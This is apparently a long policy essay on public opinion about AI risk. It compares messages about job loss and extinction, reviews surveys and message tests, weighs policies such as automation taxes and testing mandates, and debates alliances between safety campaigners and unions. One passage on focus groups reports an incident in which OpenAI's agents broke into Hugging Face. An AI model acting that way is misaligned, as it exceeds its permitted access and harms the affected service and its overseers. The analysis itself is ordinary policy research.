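Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI. The message test supports some of the explanations better than others.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a psychological account of how people cope with knowing they will die, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. If so, a book title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would get people's attention but also make them dismiss the argument.

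The results don't fit this explanation very well. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than warnings about inequality and mental health. Focus-group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots, as examples of the worst that could happen, though another person's death may be easier to think about than one's own. In a small pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks.

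Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for their argument, because it affected public opinion even though it was full of death. They argue that nuclear war wasn't remote from experience, since people knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, people can face a warning of mass death when the danger is familiar, and the obstacle for AI warnings is that the danger is unfamiliar.

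Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's abilities, on some scale, double every four months. In three years they will grow 512-fold. Someone who expects the gain of the first four months to repeat every four months will predict only a tenfold rise, so a forecast of superintelligence within a few years will sound absurd. The test didn't measure how well respondents understood growth, so its results don't show whether this lowered the score for existential risk. The same mistake should also make people underrate the threat to jobs, which depends on fast progress too, yet jobs ranked first.

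The remaining explanation is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect, which was originally a finding about memory. It fits the success of the warnings about jobs and children better than the other two explanations do. But people also seem to respond to warnings that aren't about themselves. People without children ranked the children theme second, and people over 65, many of them retired, responded strongly to the messages about jobs. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren or of the country.

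### Disbelief

A simpler possibility is that many people don't believe extinction is likely. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked American voters and AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more harmful if they happened. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 23% of the Americans who disagreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% said AI would stay under human control.

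Disbelief is hard to tell apart from avoidance, since a person who can't bear to think about extinction may well say that it won't happen. A study could separate them by making the danger more believable without making it less frightening. If avoidance is the main problem, the more believable warning should work no better than the original, and perhaps worse.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, provides an unplanned comparison of two ways to support a warning of catastrophe. Focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script supported its warning by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced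 the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

That counts against avoidance as the main explanation, although focus groups are small and Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that films such as *The Terminator* lead people to think of an AI takeover as mere entertainment. In the August groups, people brought up such films unprompted after hearing about a real incident, apparently to make sense of it.

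Respondents to the MaxDiff test judged the extinction messages nine months before the break-in, when campaigners had no comparable example to give. Messages about existential risk might do better now, but only repeating the test could show whether they would overtake those about jobs.

People may not need to believe AI could cause a catastrophe to support regulating it. In the July groups, participants backed all six policies Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The groups didn't show whether anyone would act on their views.

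### From willingness to signatures

The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would work in a campaign, because participants often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Someone who thinks this way could honestly choose a message about jobs as the best of four, then sign up for a data analysis course rather than write to her senator. The AP-NORC poll found that most Americans want the government to protect workers, so people may want this protection without demanding it.

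The best test of willingness to act is a British trial by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements. In March 2026 it randomly assigned material about different AI harms to 3,467 adults, then measured how willing they were to act. The Forum post reports these scores from its index:

| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
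| Human extinction | 14 |

The index seems to set the most mobilising harm at 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on a warning about it. The ranking is more informative. Job loss ranked above extinction, as it did in the American test, but environmental harm ranked far above job loss. Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages, which may be part of the reason jobs came first in their test.

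More than a quarter of the British participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with roughly 3% who signed petitions in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The rate was perhaps so much higher because signing was easier or because people had just spent time reading about the harms of AI. The post gives only the total, so it doesn't show whether people who read about jobs signed more often than people who read about extinction. There seems to be no American equivalent yet, although Social Change Lab planned experiments in both countries in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

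The post suggests that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. That would explain why job loss motivates people less than its prominence in opinion polls suggests. Opponents of a data centre can go to a planning meeting and try to stop a particular project, while a bookkeeper who thinks software will replace her in five years has no such meeting to attend or project to stop.

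For real-world evidence, the post compares a protest with a petition. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the developers' plan failed. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than going to a protest. It also isn't evidence for warnings about jobs, since opponents of data centres mostly complain about water, electricity bills and noise.

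Trippenbach and colleagues studied Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. Google reports searches relative to the busiest point on the chart, so a large spike in one term makes the others look close to zero. Still, a news story about one teenager seems to have led more people to look up regulation than three years of warnings about extinction did. Searching takes even less effort than signing a petition, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it doesn't predict lasting political action.

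National averages may be a poor guide, because most people never protest or write to a politician. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) sorted the respondents of the five-country survey into 20 groups and picked out five that tend to take civic action and either worry about AI or have jobs exposed to it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly, go to protests and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" vote, sign petitions and feel fairly safe at work, but worry about future generations, climate change and AI in warfare. The first group might respond to warnings about jobs, and the second to warnings about catastrophe. Campaigners would learn more from testing the 18 messages on these two groups alone than from another national ranking.

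Warnings about extinction may also persuade politicians without reaching a mass audience. According to the Forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to support AI safety measures publicly. But signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that a powerful industry opposes, and she may need to hear from her voters before she does the latter.

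## Does each concern lead to different policies?

Of eight commonly proposed AI policies, three would mainly help workers, three would mainly reduce catastrophic risk, and two could do both. Voters don't seem to separate the policies this way. In a seven-country experiment, people wanted rules that put safety ahead of innovation about as much for AI in the workplace as for AI in warfare. But a government could satisfy people who fear for jobs without making AI less dangerous, or make AI safe while it still replaces them at work.

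### What each policy would do

The table describes how each policy could work if a government enforced it.

| Policy | Effect on job loss | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automated dismissal | Small: a person has to approve each dismissal | None |
| Retraining and income support | Doesn't prevent losses, but makes them less harmful | None |
| Taxes on automation | Makes it more expensive to replace workers | Very small: developers may sell less and have less to invest |
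| Data-centre moratorium | Limits the computing power available to run AI at work | Limits the computing power available to train stronger systems, unless companies build abroad |
| Mandatory testing | None | Can reveal dangerous abilities before release, if the tests are good enough |
| Outside audits | None, unless auditors also inspect employers | Makes it harder for developers to hide or overlook problems |
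| Development slowdown | Gives workers and schools more time to adapt | Gives researchers more time to make systems safe |
| Ban on superintelligence | Protects only the jobs that weaker AI can't do | Prevents the systems most likely to escape control, if every country complies |

"Limits on automated dismissal" can mean two things. A law might forbid software from firing people without a manager's approval, which protects workers from unfair decisions but lets the manager replace them with AI. A stricter law might forbid employers from dismissing people because AI can do their work. That would protect existing jobs, though an employer could still leave posts empty when people retire.

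Income support and retraining also differ in what they replace. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), which examines how automation could affect wellbeing, lists basic income, job guarantees and retraining funds among current proposals, and notes that many of them take into account the benefits of work beyond money. A basic income replaces a translator's pay but not her colleagues or her sense of being useful. If she fears losing those, only a job would address her concern.

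Taxes on automation are the most direct attempt to save jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains in an economic model why firms might automate too much without one. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and all the firms that sell to them lose business. If the loss from automating one task is ℓ and N firms share it equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of it. The rest falls on its rivals, so the model sets the tax at that amount:

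tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In a made-up example with ten firms and a loss of $10,000, the firm that automates loses $1,000 and pays a $9,000 tax. The government doesn't have to get the rate exactly right. In the model, the harm grows with the square of the distortion, so a tax that removed half the distortion would remove three-quarters of the harm. A bigger difficulty is that tax inspectors would have to know how much each firm has automated.

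Such a tax might also be temporary. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites research from 2022 in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger people choose their occupations knowing what robots can do.

Mandatory testing for dangerous abilities would not protect a bookkeeper's job, because an AI could do her work perfectly and have none of those abilities. A ban on superintelligence might not protect her job either, since AI doesn't have to outperform humans at everything to keep accounts. The ban would matter more to someone who expects AI to take over nearly all work.

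The effect of a data-centre moratorium depends on how companies use the computing power they already have. If they used it to train new models and left less for customers, the moratorium would protect jobs but do little about catastrophic risk. If they gave priority to serving customers, it would reduce catastrophic risk but do little to protect jobs. The American politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced a bill for such a moratorium, which *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, lists in its references.

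### What people want rules to achieve

If people chose policies based on the mechanisms in the table, they would probably want different rules for AI that threatens jobs than for AI that could kill. Lundgren and Tallberg tested a similar idea in December 2025. Each of their 14,239 participants compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Each proposal had three randomly assigned features: its aim (making people safer from AI harms or strengthening technological innovation), who would develop it (government authorities or technology firms), and where it would apply (nationally or internationally). Participants chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a seven-point scale. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that participants would choose a proposal.

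| Feature of the proposal | All areas | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rather than innovation | +12.5 | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Government rather than technology firms | +2.9 | +0.6 (not significant) | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International rather than national | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The figures for each area have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the preference for safety was practically the same in all three.

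The gap was only 12 points partly because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time. The figure for Americans was about 65%, well below what a direct question found. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80% of American voters said that regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% chose promoting innovation. People in the experiment also had to weigh the other two features, and many weren't reading closely. About 44% of the American participants failed an attention check, though it was a demanding one.

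It is hard to know what people meant by safety. Before the workplace questions, they read that AI could replace many jobs and disrupt labour markets, so some may have taken "safety against AI harms" to include keeping their jobs. Someone who wanted retraining and someone who wanted compulsory testing could both have chosen safety, and the results would not distinguish them. The warfare questions don't measure only catastrophic-risk concern either, because their introduction mentioned responsibility and the laws of war as well as weapons with little human oversight.

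Whether people preferred government or technology firms did depend on the area, and they had no clear preference for the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority there because firms are the ones using AI. But the option in the question was rules developed by technology firms, and most people don't work for one. Trade unions and employers' associations weren't options, so a worker who wanted them to write the rules couldn't choose that answer.

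The preference for government was also less firm than the averages suggest. It was about 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third areas people considered than in the first, which implies a preference of only about half a point in the first, too small to distinguish from none. People saw the areas in random order, so this doesn't explain why the workplace differed from the others. But it suggests that many people had no settled view on who should regulate AI until they had answered several questions about it.

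The pooled results average over large differences between countries. Safety raised the chance of choosing a proposal by 22 points in Britain and 21 in Germany, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. The effects in India and China fell just short of statistical significance. Chinese participants had the strongest preference for government over technology firms (10 points), while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms.

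Different concerns about AI went with the same regulatory preference. People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as more of a risk, expected AI at work to affect them badly, or expected harm from AI in policing or warfare. The expectation about work is the study's closest measure of job-loss concern, although AI can also harm workers by monitoring them or setting their schedules.

Perceived risk was a much weaker predictor of whether people thought AI needed regulation at all. The correlation was only 0.11, so perceived risk alone would explain about 1% of the variation. In the American study by Bullock and colleagues, which used a longer measure of risk, the correlation between perceived risk and support for a slowdown was 0.60. One reason for the difference may be that almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", while supporting a slowdown means accepting a trade-off.

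Occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as a sign that worry about jobs is widely shared. But their occupational categories were so broad that translators and surgeons both count as professionals, although AI threatens translators far more. Social position did affect what people wanted rules to achieve. Managers and professionals with high incomes and a university education had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these advantages. They may expect to gain from AI, but it's unclear from this comparison whether their jobs, income or education made the difference.

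### Why ideology mattered in one survey but not another

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the left and right were about equally likely to want AI regulated. On the seven-point scale, the left scored 0.09 points above the centre and the right 0.04 below it, and neither difference was significant. But in SCOaPP-11, the 11-country survey that Social Europe reported, ideology was the best individual predictor of how strictly people wanted governments to regulate AI.

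The obvious explanation is that SCOaPP-11 asked about AI that displaces workers. Left and right have long disagreed about how far governments should interfere when firms cut jobs, so a question about job losses may bring up that disagreement in a way that a general question about AI does not. Lundgren and Tallberg's measure of ideology makes this more plausible. It combined views on income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone. If economic ideology shaped opinion on AI in general, this measure should have picked it up.

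But the surveys also differed in that Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, while SCOaPP-11 asked how strict the rules should be. Ideology could matter little for whether people want rules but a lot for how strict they want them to be, even if the question had nothing to do with jobs. Fear of uncontrollable AI showed this pattern in the German telephone survey.

The choice of countries could matter too. SCOaPP-11 covered 11 rich democracies, whereas more than half of Lundgren and Tallberg's participants lived in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Views on public ownership may be linked to opinions about AI differently in China than in Germany, and averaging the countries could hide a left-right divide in some of them. Ideology may also have ranked first in SCOaPP-11 partly because of which other factors the analysis included. Social Europe's article doesn't say whether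 one of them was how dangerous people thought AI was.

In American polls, the political divide depends a lot on the question asked. The table includes results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) and an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
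|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation should protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News, May 2026 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 38% | 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
| Oppose a new data centre in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 | Los Angeles Times, September 2026 |
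| The federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 |

The parties largely agree on what rules should achieve but differ more on how fast AI should develop and whether the government is doing enough. Some of the disagreement about the government surely reflects opinions of Donald Trump. Party is only a rough guide to ideology, but in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, liberals were more likely than conservatives to favour a careful approach. That poll was conducted in the same month as Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

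Jobs alone don't seem to divide the parties much. Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to protect workers, and majorities of both see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs. They disagree far more about inequality, since 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans see a high risk that AI will increase it. SCOaPP-11 asked about company profits as well as job losses, and the answers may partly reflect who people thought deserved the gains.

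The focus on uses that displace jobs probably explains part of the difference, but strictness, profits and the choice of countries could each contribute. Researchers could test this by asking the same people how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers and AI that might escape human control. If ideology predicted only the answers about AI that replaces workers, the focus on jobs would be the reason for the difference.

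### Which fears go with which policies?

The best evidence would be a poll that compared support for several policies among people who fear job losses and people who fear catastrophe, but pollsters usually publish results by party and age instead. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters, and its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that they preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute's detailed results, in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), compare groups such as men and women or Trump and Harris voters, but they don't show whether the people who wanted safeguards were thinking of extinction or unemployment.

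The CBS News poll comes closer, since people who wanted the government to restrict AI were more worried about jobs, but "restrict" could mean almost any policy in the table.

Academic surveys often combine the two fears. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of support for military AI in nine countries, measured perceived risk by combining four questions into a single scale. The questions covered widespread unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and existential threats to humanity. Analysing them separately would show whether people who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction differ in their support for the same policy.

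The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 66% of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These figures set bounds on how much each concern overlaps with opposition to data centres. People who saw a high risk of extinction could make up at most half of the opponents, while those who saw a high risk to jobs must make up at least 47% and could be nearly all of them.

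By the same calculation, at least half of the two-thirds who thought the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI did not see a high risk of extinction. Some of them may still have wanted stricter rules because of that risk, since even a small chance that AI will kill everyone can be reason enough. But a campaign that appealed only to people who see the danger as high would miss at least half of those who want more regulation.

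The Annenberg survey could show directly whether people who worry about their own jobs are more likely to oppose data centres. It asked respondents about new data centres in their area and how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Opposition may have changed little between this survey and an October poll in which 72% opposed a local data centre. Only 49% of Annenberg's respondents were opposed, but 30% chose "neither", and 70% of those who took a side were opposed.

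### When a policy satisfies only one concern

Addressing one concern can leave the other unresolved. Suppose a government introduces generous wage insurance and retraining, and AI also creates plenty of new jobs. People who supported regulation because they feared unemployment might be content to let development continue, but a system that escaped human control would still be just as dangerous. Suppose instead that researchers find a way to keep very capable AI under control, and that this AI passes every test and takes over most paid work. People who feared only catastrophe could relax, but the job losses that others feared would have happened.

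This is the substitution problem: a policy that satisfies one concern can remove the pressure for policies that address the other.

Several findings suggest that the first scenario is realistic. In SCOaPP-11, demand for strict rules fell when job losses came with new jobs, and it was relatively low in Denmark and Norway, where unemployment insurance is generous. Britons who had used ChatGPT in an experiment wanted more retraining and fewer limits on AI. However, SCOaPP-11's questions about strictness covered only AI that displaces workers. Someone who accepts looser rules on such AI because new jobs have appeared may still want compulsory testing for systems that could help make a biological weapon.

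In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, an automation tax is justified because laid-off workers spend less and other firms lose business. The government could spend the tax revenue on wage insurance, severance pay or retraining. The more these payments replace what workers have lost, the more workers can spend and the less business other firms lose. Better compensation therefore weakens the economic case for discouraging automation, and the tax should be lower.

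How a government pays for compensation could also give people a reason to want faster development. If an automation tax funded a basic income, the payments might depend on firms continuing to automate. A pensioner who once wanted AI slowed down might then oppose a slowdown because it would cut her income.

Only some voters would be satisfied by compensation for lost jobs alone. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, at least 22% saw a threat to workers but did not say that AI could endanger humankind, and a government could satisfy these voters without making AI safer. At most 16% were worried only about the danger to humankind, so fewer people would be content with safe AI that put everyone out of work. Most of the rest had both concerns. A policy that addressed only one would leave them worried about the other, though perhaps less likely to make AI a priority when they vote.

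Compensation might also fail to satisfy people who fear for jobs. Retraining might not reassure a 50-year-old accountant who expects AI to be able to do her next job by the time she has trained for it. In October, only 13% of Americans saw a big chance that AI would create many new jobs, so many would doubt a promise of new jobs.

Researchers have studied the second scenario less, but its effects could come sooner. Testing and audits give employers a reason to trust AI. A hospital or bank that had hesitated to replace staff might go ahead once an independent body had certified a system. Social Europe makes a related criticism of the safety measures AI companies favour, which aim to keep powerful systems under human control. A system that its developers fully control can still take people's jobs and leave most of the gains with shareholders.

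### Slowing down, and what to slow

A slowdown is the policy that most clearly serves both concerns, because workers and safety researchers could both use more time. It is also popular. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, and about eight in ten thought the same about keeping AI under human control. For each of these priorities, at least 44% of adults must have both considered it highly important and thought AI was developing too fast.

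In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But a careful approach need not be slow, and some of these voters may have wanted better testing.

People who agree on a slowdown may want to slow different things. Someone worried about catastrophe wants companies to delay training more capable systems, but may not mind if every office uses the existing ones. Someone worried about jobs has more to fear from that office use, because employers could spend years finding ways to replace workers with current systems even if companies stopped training new ones. Slower adoption would protect workers but leave a company free to build a dangerous system in its laboratory.

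A law could slow both job losses and the development of dangerous AI, for example by limiting the total computing power that companies may use. A data-centre moratorium is a crude way to do this, and it has majority support. But people who oppose data centres mainly because of the noise or the electricity bills might be satisfied if the company built somewhere else.

People with either concern could also support an independent AI authority. In SCOaPP-11, a majority in every country wanted one to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents may not all have had the same authority in mind, since inspecting laboratories for dangerous systems requires different staff and legal powers from investigating layoffs.

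The two groups could also disagree about when a slowdown should end. People who fear job loss might accept faster development once workers had good insurance and new jobs, even if nobody yet knew how to control the next generation of AI. Those who fear catastrophe might accept it while unemployment was still rising, provided tests showed the systems were safe.

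## Should campaigners worried about catastrophe ally with people worried about jobs?

An alliance makes most sense on particular policies that both groups want. Campaigners worried about catastrophe have experts but few followers, whereas trade unions have members, money and the ability to strike. But a government can often satisfy people who fear for their jobs without making AI any safer, so in a merged movement the campaigners worried about catastrophe could easily get nothing. Surveys can measure how many people hold each concern and what they say would move them to act, but not what would happen once the two groups had to bargain over a law.

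### A cause without a constituency

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the race to build more powerful AI. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, treats the low turnout as part of a larger failure to engage "normies", or ordinary people outside the field. For years, people worried about catastrophic AI talked mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race. Industry lobbyists and populist politicians have since filled the gap. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million.

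Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says in the essay that campaigners will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone, and need to join forces with groups that have power of their own. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction, but thinks campaigners should start with what people already care about, such as their children or a nearby data centre. He wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, which customers, workers and investors can do more easily than researchers can.

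Survey evidence supports part of this argument. In an American message test and a British trial, people said job loss would move them to act more than extinction would. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research showing that policymakers in democracies respond to public demand, at least in critical constituencies. But the people who tell pollsters that AI threatens jobs are not an organised group, and probably few of them have done anything about it. A union's leverage comes from contracts, strikes and reliable voters, which opinion polls don't measure. The essay concedes that there are no hard numbers showing that a broader movement would make AI regulation easier to pass.

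Some campaigners think they can manage without allies. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that ControlAI was right to ignore advice to focus on "current issues". In just over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed a campaign that speaks openly about extinction and superintelligence. An alliance with workers might still help when those lawmakers have to vote against the industry's wishes.

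### Could unemployment lead to a ban on frontier research?

A much more ambitious case for alliance appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, want a long-lasting international ban on developing advanced AI, and they think displaced workers could bring it about. They were replying to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can pass off a small accident as a technical fault, that a very large one may come too late, and that a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it. Job losses are harder to explain away. Their argument goes like this:

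1. AI quickly replaces workers in many occupations. People need time to find new work or retrain, and some don't bother because they expect AI to take the next job too.
2. Unemployed and worried workers become angry, as the Luddites did when machines replaced textile workers in nineteenth-century England.
3. Because the shock is sudden and plainly comes from outside, workers see it as a shared problem. Unions coordinate across borders, and employers' organisations and small businesses that face losses may join them.
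4. This coalition is strong enough to make governments freeze AI at a level where it can't threaten more jobs.
5. The freeze also stops the systems that could threaten humanity's survival, even if few of its supporters had those in mind.

The third step depends on how quickly AI replaces people. If it happens gradually, new jobs appear, governments can calm the angriest workers with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for not learning new skills. Participants in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe often saw retraining as their own responsibility, which fits this last point.

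The uncomfortable implication is that campaigners worried about catastrophe might, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose anything that softens it, including labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income. They would then want some of the workers they were allied with to lose their jobs.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious, but they consider it more acceptable than letting accidents happen. They argue that it is normally acceptable for firms to replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits nearly everyone in the long run. That defence doesn't fit the plan very well, because the plan is meant to stop AI's progress, and with it much of the long-run benefit that is supposed to make the harm acceptable.

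Sterri and Skjelbred also describe how rapid unemployment could make a catastrophe more likely. It could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, and raise tension between countries. A group that had hastened job losses would also struggle to lead the workers who wanted to stop those losses. They suggest that some people in AI safety could speed up automation while others built the coalition, but they leave open whether anyone could keep this arrangement secret, which publishing the idea in a journal has probably made harder.

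The fourth step looks weakest. A bookkeeper who has lost her job to an existing system gains little from a ban on training a stronger one. She might instead demand limits on how employers use AI, but Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on deployment would leave investors free to fund dangerous research. Alternatively, she might settle for another job, as the answers in SCOaPP-11 suggest.

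A campaigner can reject the plan to speed up automation and still work with unions when job losses happen. Most people in the debate have this more modest alliance in mind.

### Would jobs crowd out catastrophe?

In early 2025, Anton Leicht warned in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that worries about employment tend to dominate any issue they become part of. Voters notice when people around them lose work, and their own job security strongly influences how they vote. Every major party also knows how to campaign on jobs, so politicians could apply old policies to AI without thinking much about what is new about it. Journalists would first ask which occupations a new model threatened, and would ask about its safety later, if at all.

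Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes three strategies for people who want AI to be safer, each with its own risk.

| Strategy | Why it might work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ally with the workers and industries that AI threatens | They also want AI to slow down, and a backlash could carry safety rules with it | Officials who favour technology stop listening |
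| Ally with the people promoting AI | They have influence in the current American government, and many safety advocates also expect AI to bring great benefits | A backlash against AI hits the safety advocates too |
| Stay out, and offer ideas to both sides | It avoids either backlash | No politician has a strong reason to pay for costly rules, and one group that takes sides can make all of them look partisan |

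The second strategy has probably become less attractive since he wrote. Leicht argues in *The Devil You Know* that the technology executives and investors allied with the Republicans get their way most easily on issues that few voters notice. Judging by the November exit polls, AI is no longer one of those issues.

The first strategy has problems too. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* described catastrophic risk as a very junior partner in the coalition against AI. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill for a data-centre moratorium, Sanders talked at length about extinction, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The article quotes Leicht, who says safety advocates will lose when the groups have to make trade-offs, because environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies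 and more supporters.

Its author, Shakeel Hashim, still thinks joining the populists may be the only way for catastrophic risk to get a hearing. This is the main reply to Leicht, because an alliance can't crowd catastrophic risk out of a law that would have omitted it anyway. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, one mentioned "takeover" and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks. Other organisations evidently won't raise the subject unprompted. This may be because they would make poor allies or because nobody has talked to them about it.

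The disagreement depends on how likely campaigners are to succeed alone and how likely their demands are to survive negotiations in an alliance. As a made-up example, suppose campaigners have a 5% chance of getting a compulsory-testing law passed on their own. With the unions, they would have a 30% chance of passing some AI law, but only a 25% chance of keeping the testing clause in it. That gives a 7.5% chance of compulsory testing, so the alliance is worthwhile. If the chance of keeping the clause were only 10%, the overall chance would fall to 3%, and they would do better alone. McCoy seems to put the chance of success alone close to zero, in which case almost any alliance is an improvement. Leicht is more worried about whether the clause would survive.

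Surveys provide little evidence about either number. They do suggest that unemployment would be the dominant issue, since people in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey ranked it as a more important problem than AI. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's immediate harms, so one worry doesn't have to push out the other. But the two issues could still compete for limited time in parliament.

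### Winning the wrong law

An alliance might pass a law that does little for safety and makes further laws harder to pass. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI, fears that this is happening with data centres. He cites Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year state ban on new data centres would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked ones elsewhere. Politicians who supported the ban could still claim to have acted on AI, and might then be less willing to support a second bill regulating the most powerful models.

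A law on automated dismissals could have the same effect, which would be an example of the substitution problem. But Masley is unsure about his prediction and accepts that the public might get both a moratorium and serious regulation of models. A first law can also make a second one easier to pass if it creates an agency and a habit of regulating.

Much of Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, his original case against building a popular movement, concerns how movements hold together. He argues that the rules that would make AI safer change as the technology does. A movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Experts can change their minds quickly, but members of a mass movement may take a new demand as a betrayal.

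Members also need to see progress. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, but statisticians count the unemployed every month. Members of a joint movement would therefore probably come to measure success by that number, even if they had joined for another reason.

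Some demands would suit both groups and need less revision. One is for an independent AI authority, which could update its safety tests without campaigners having to change their demand. Surveys show that the idea is popular, but they don't measure whether unions would fight as hard for the authority's power to inspect laboratories as for its power to investigate layoffs.

### What experts could lose

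Leicht thinks AI safety has two assets, genuine public support and respected experts, and that building a movement would endanger both. As an example of the first, he argues that 99 American senators voted against a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the public opposition to it was genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters think. If they learn that a well-funded organisation recruited the protesters, the protest is no longer good evidence of that.

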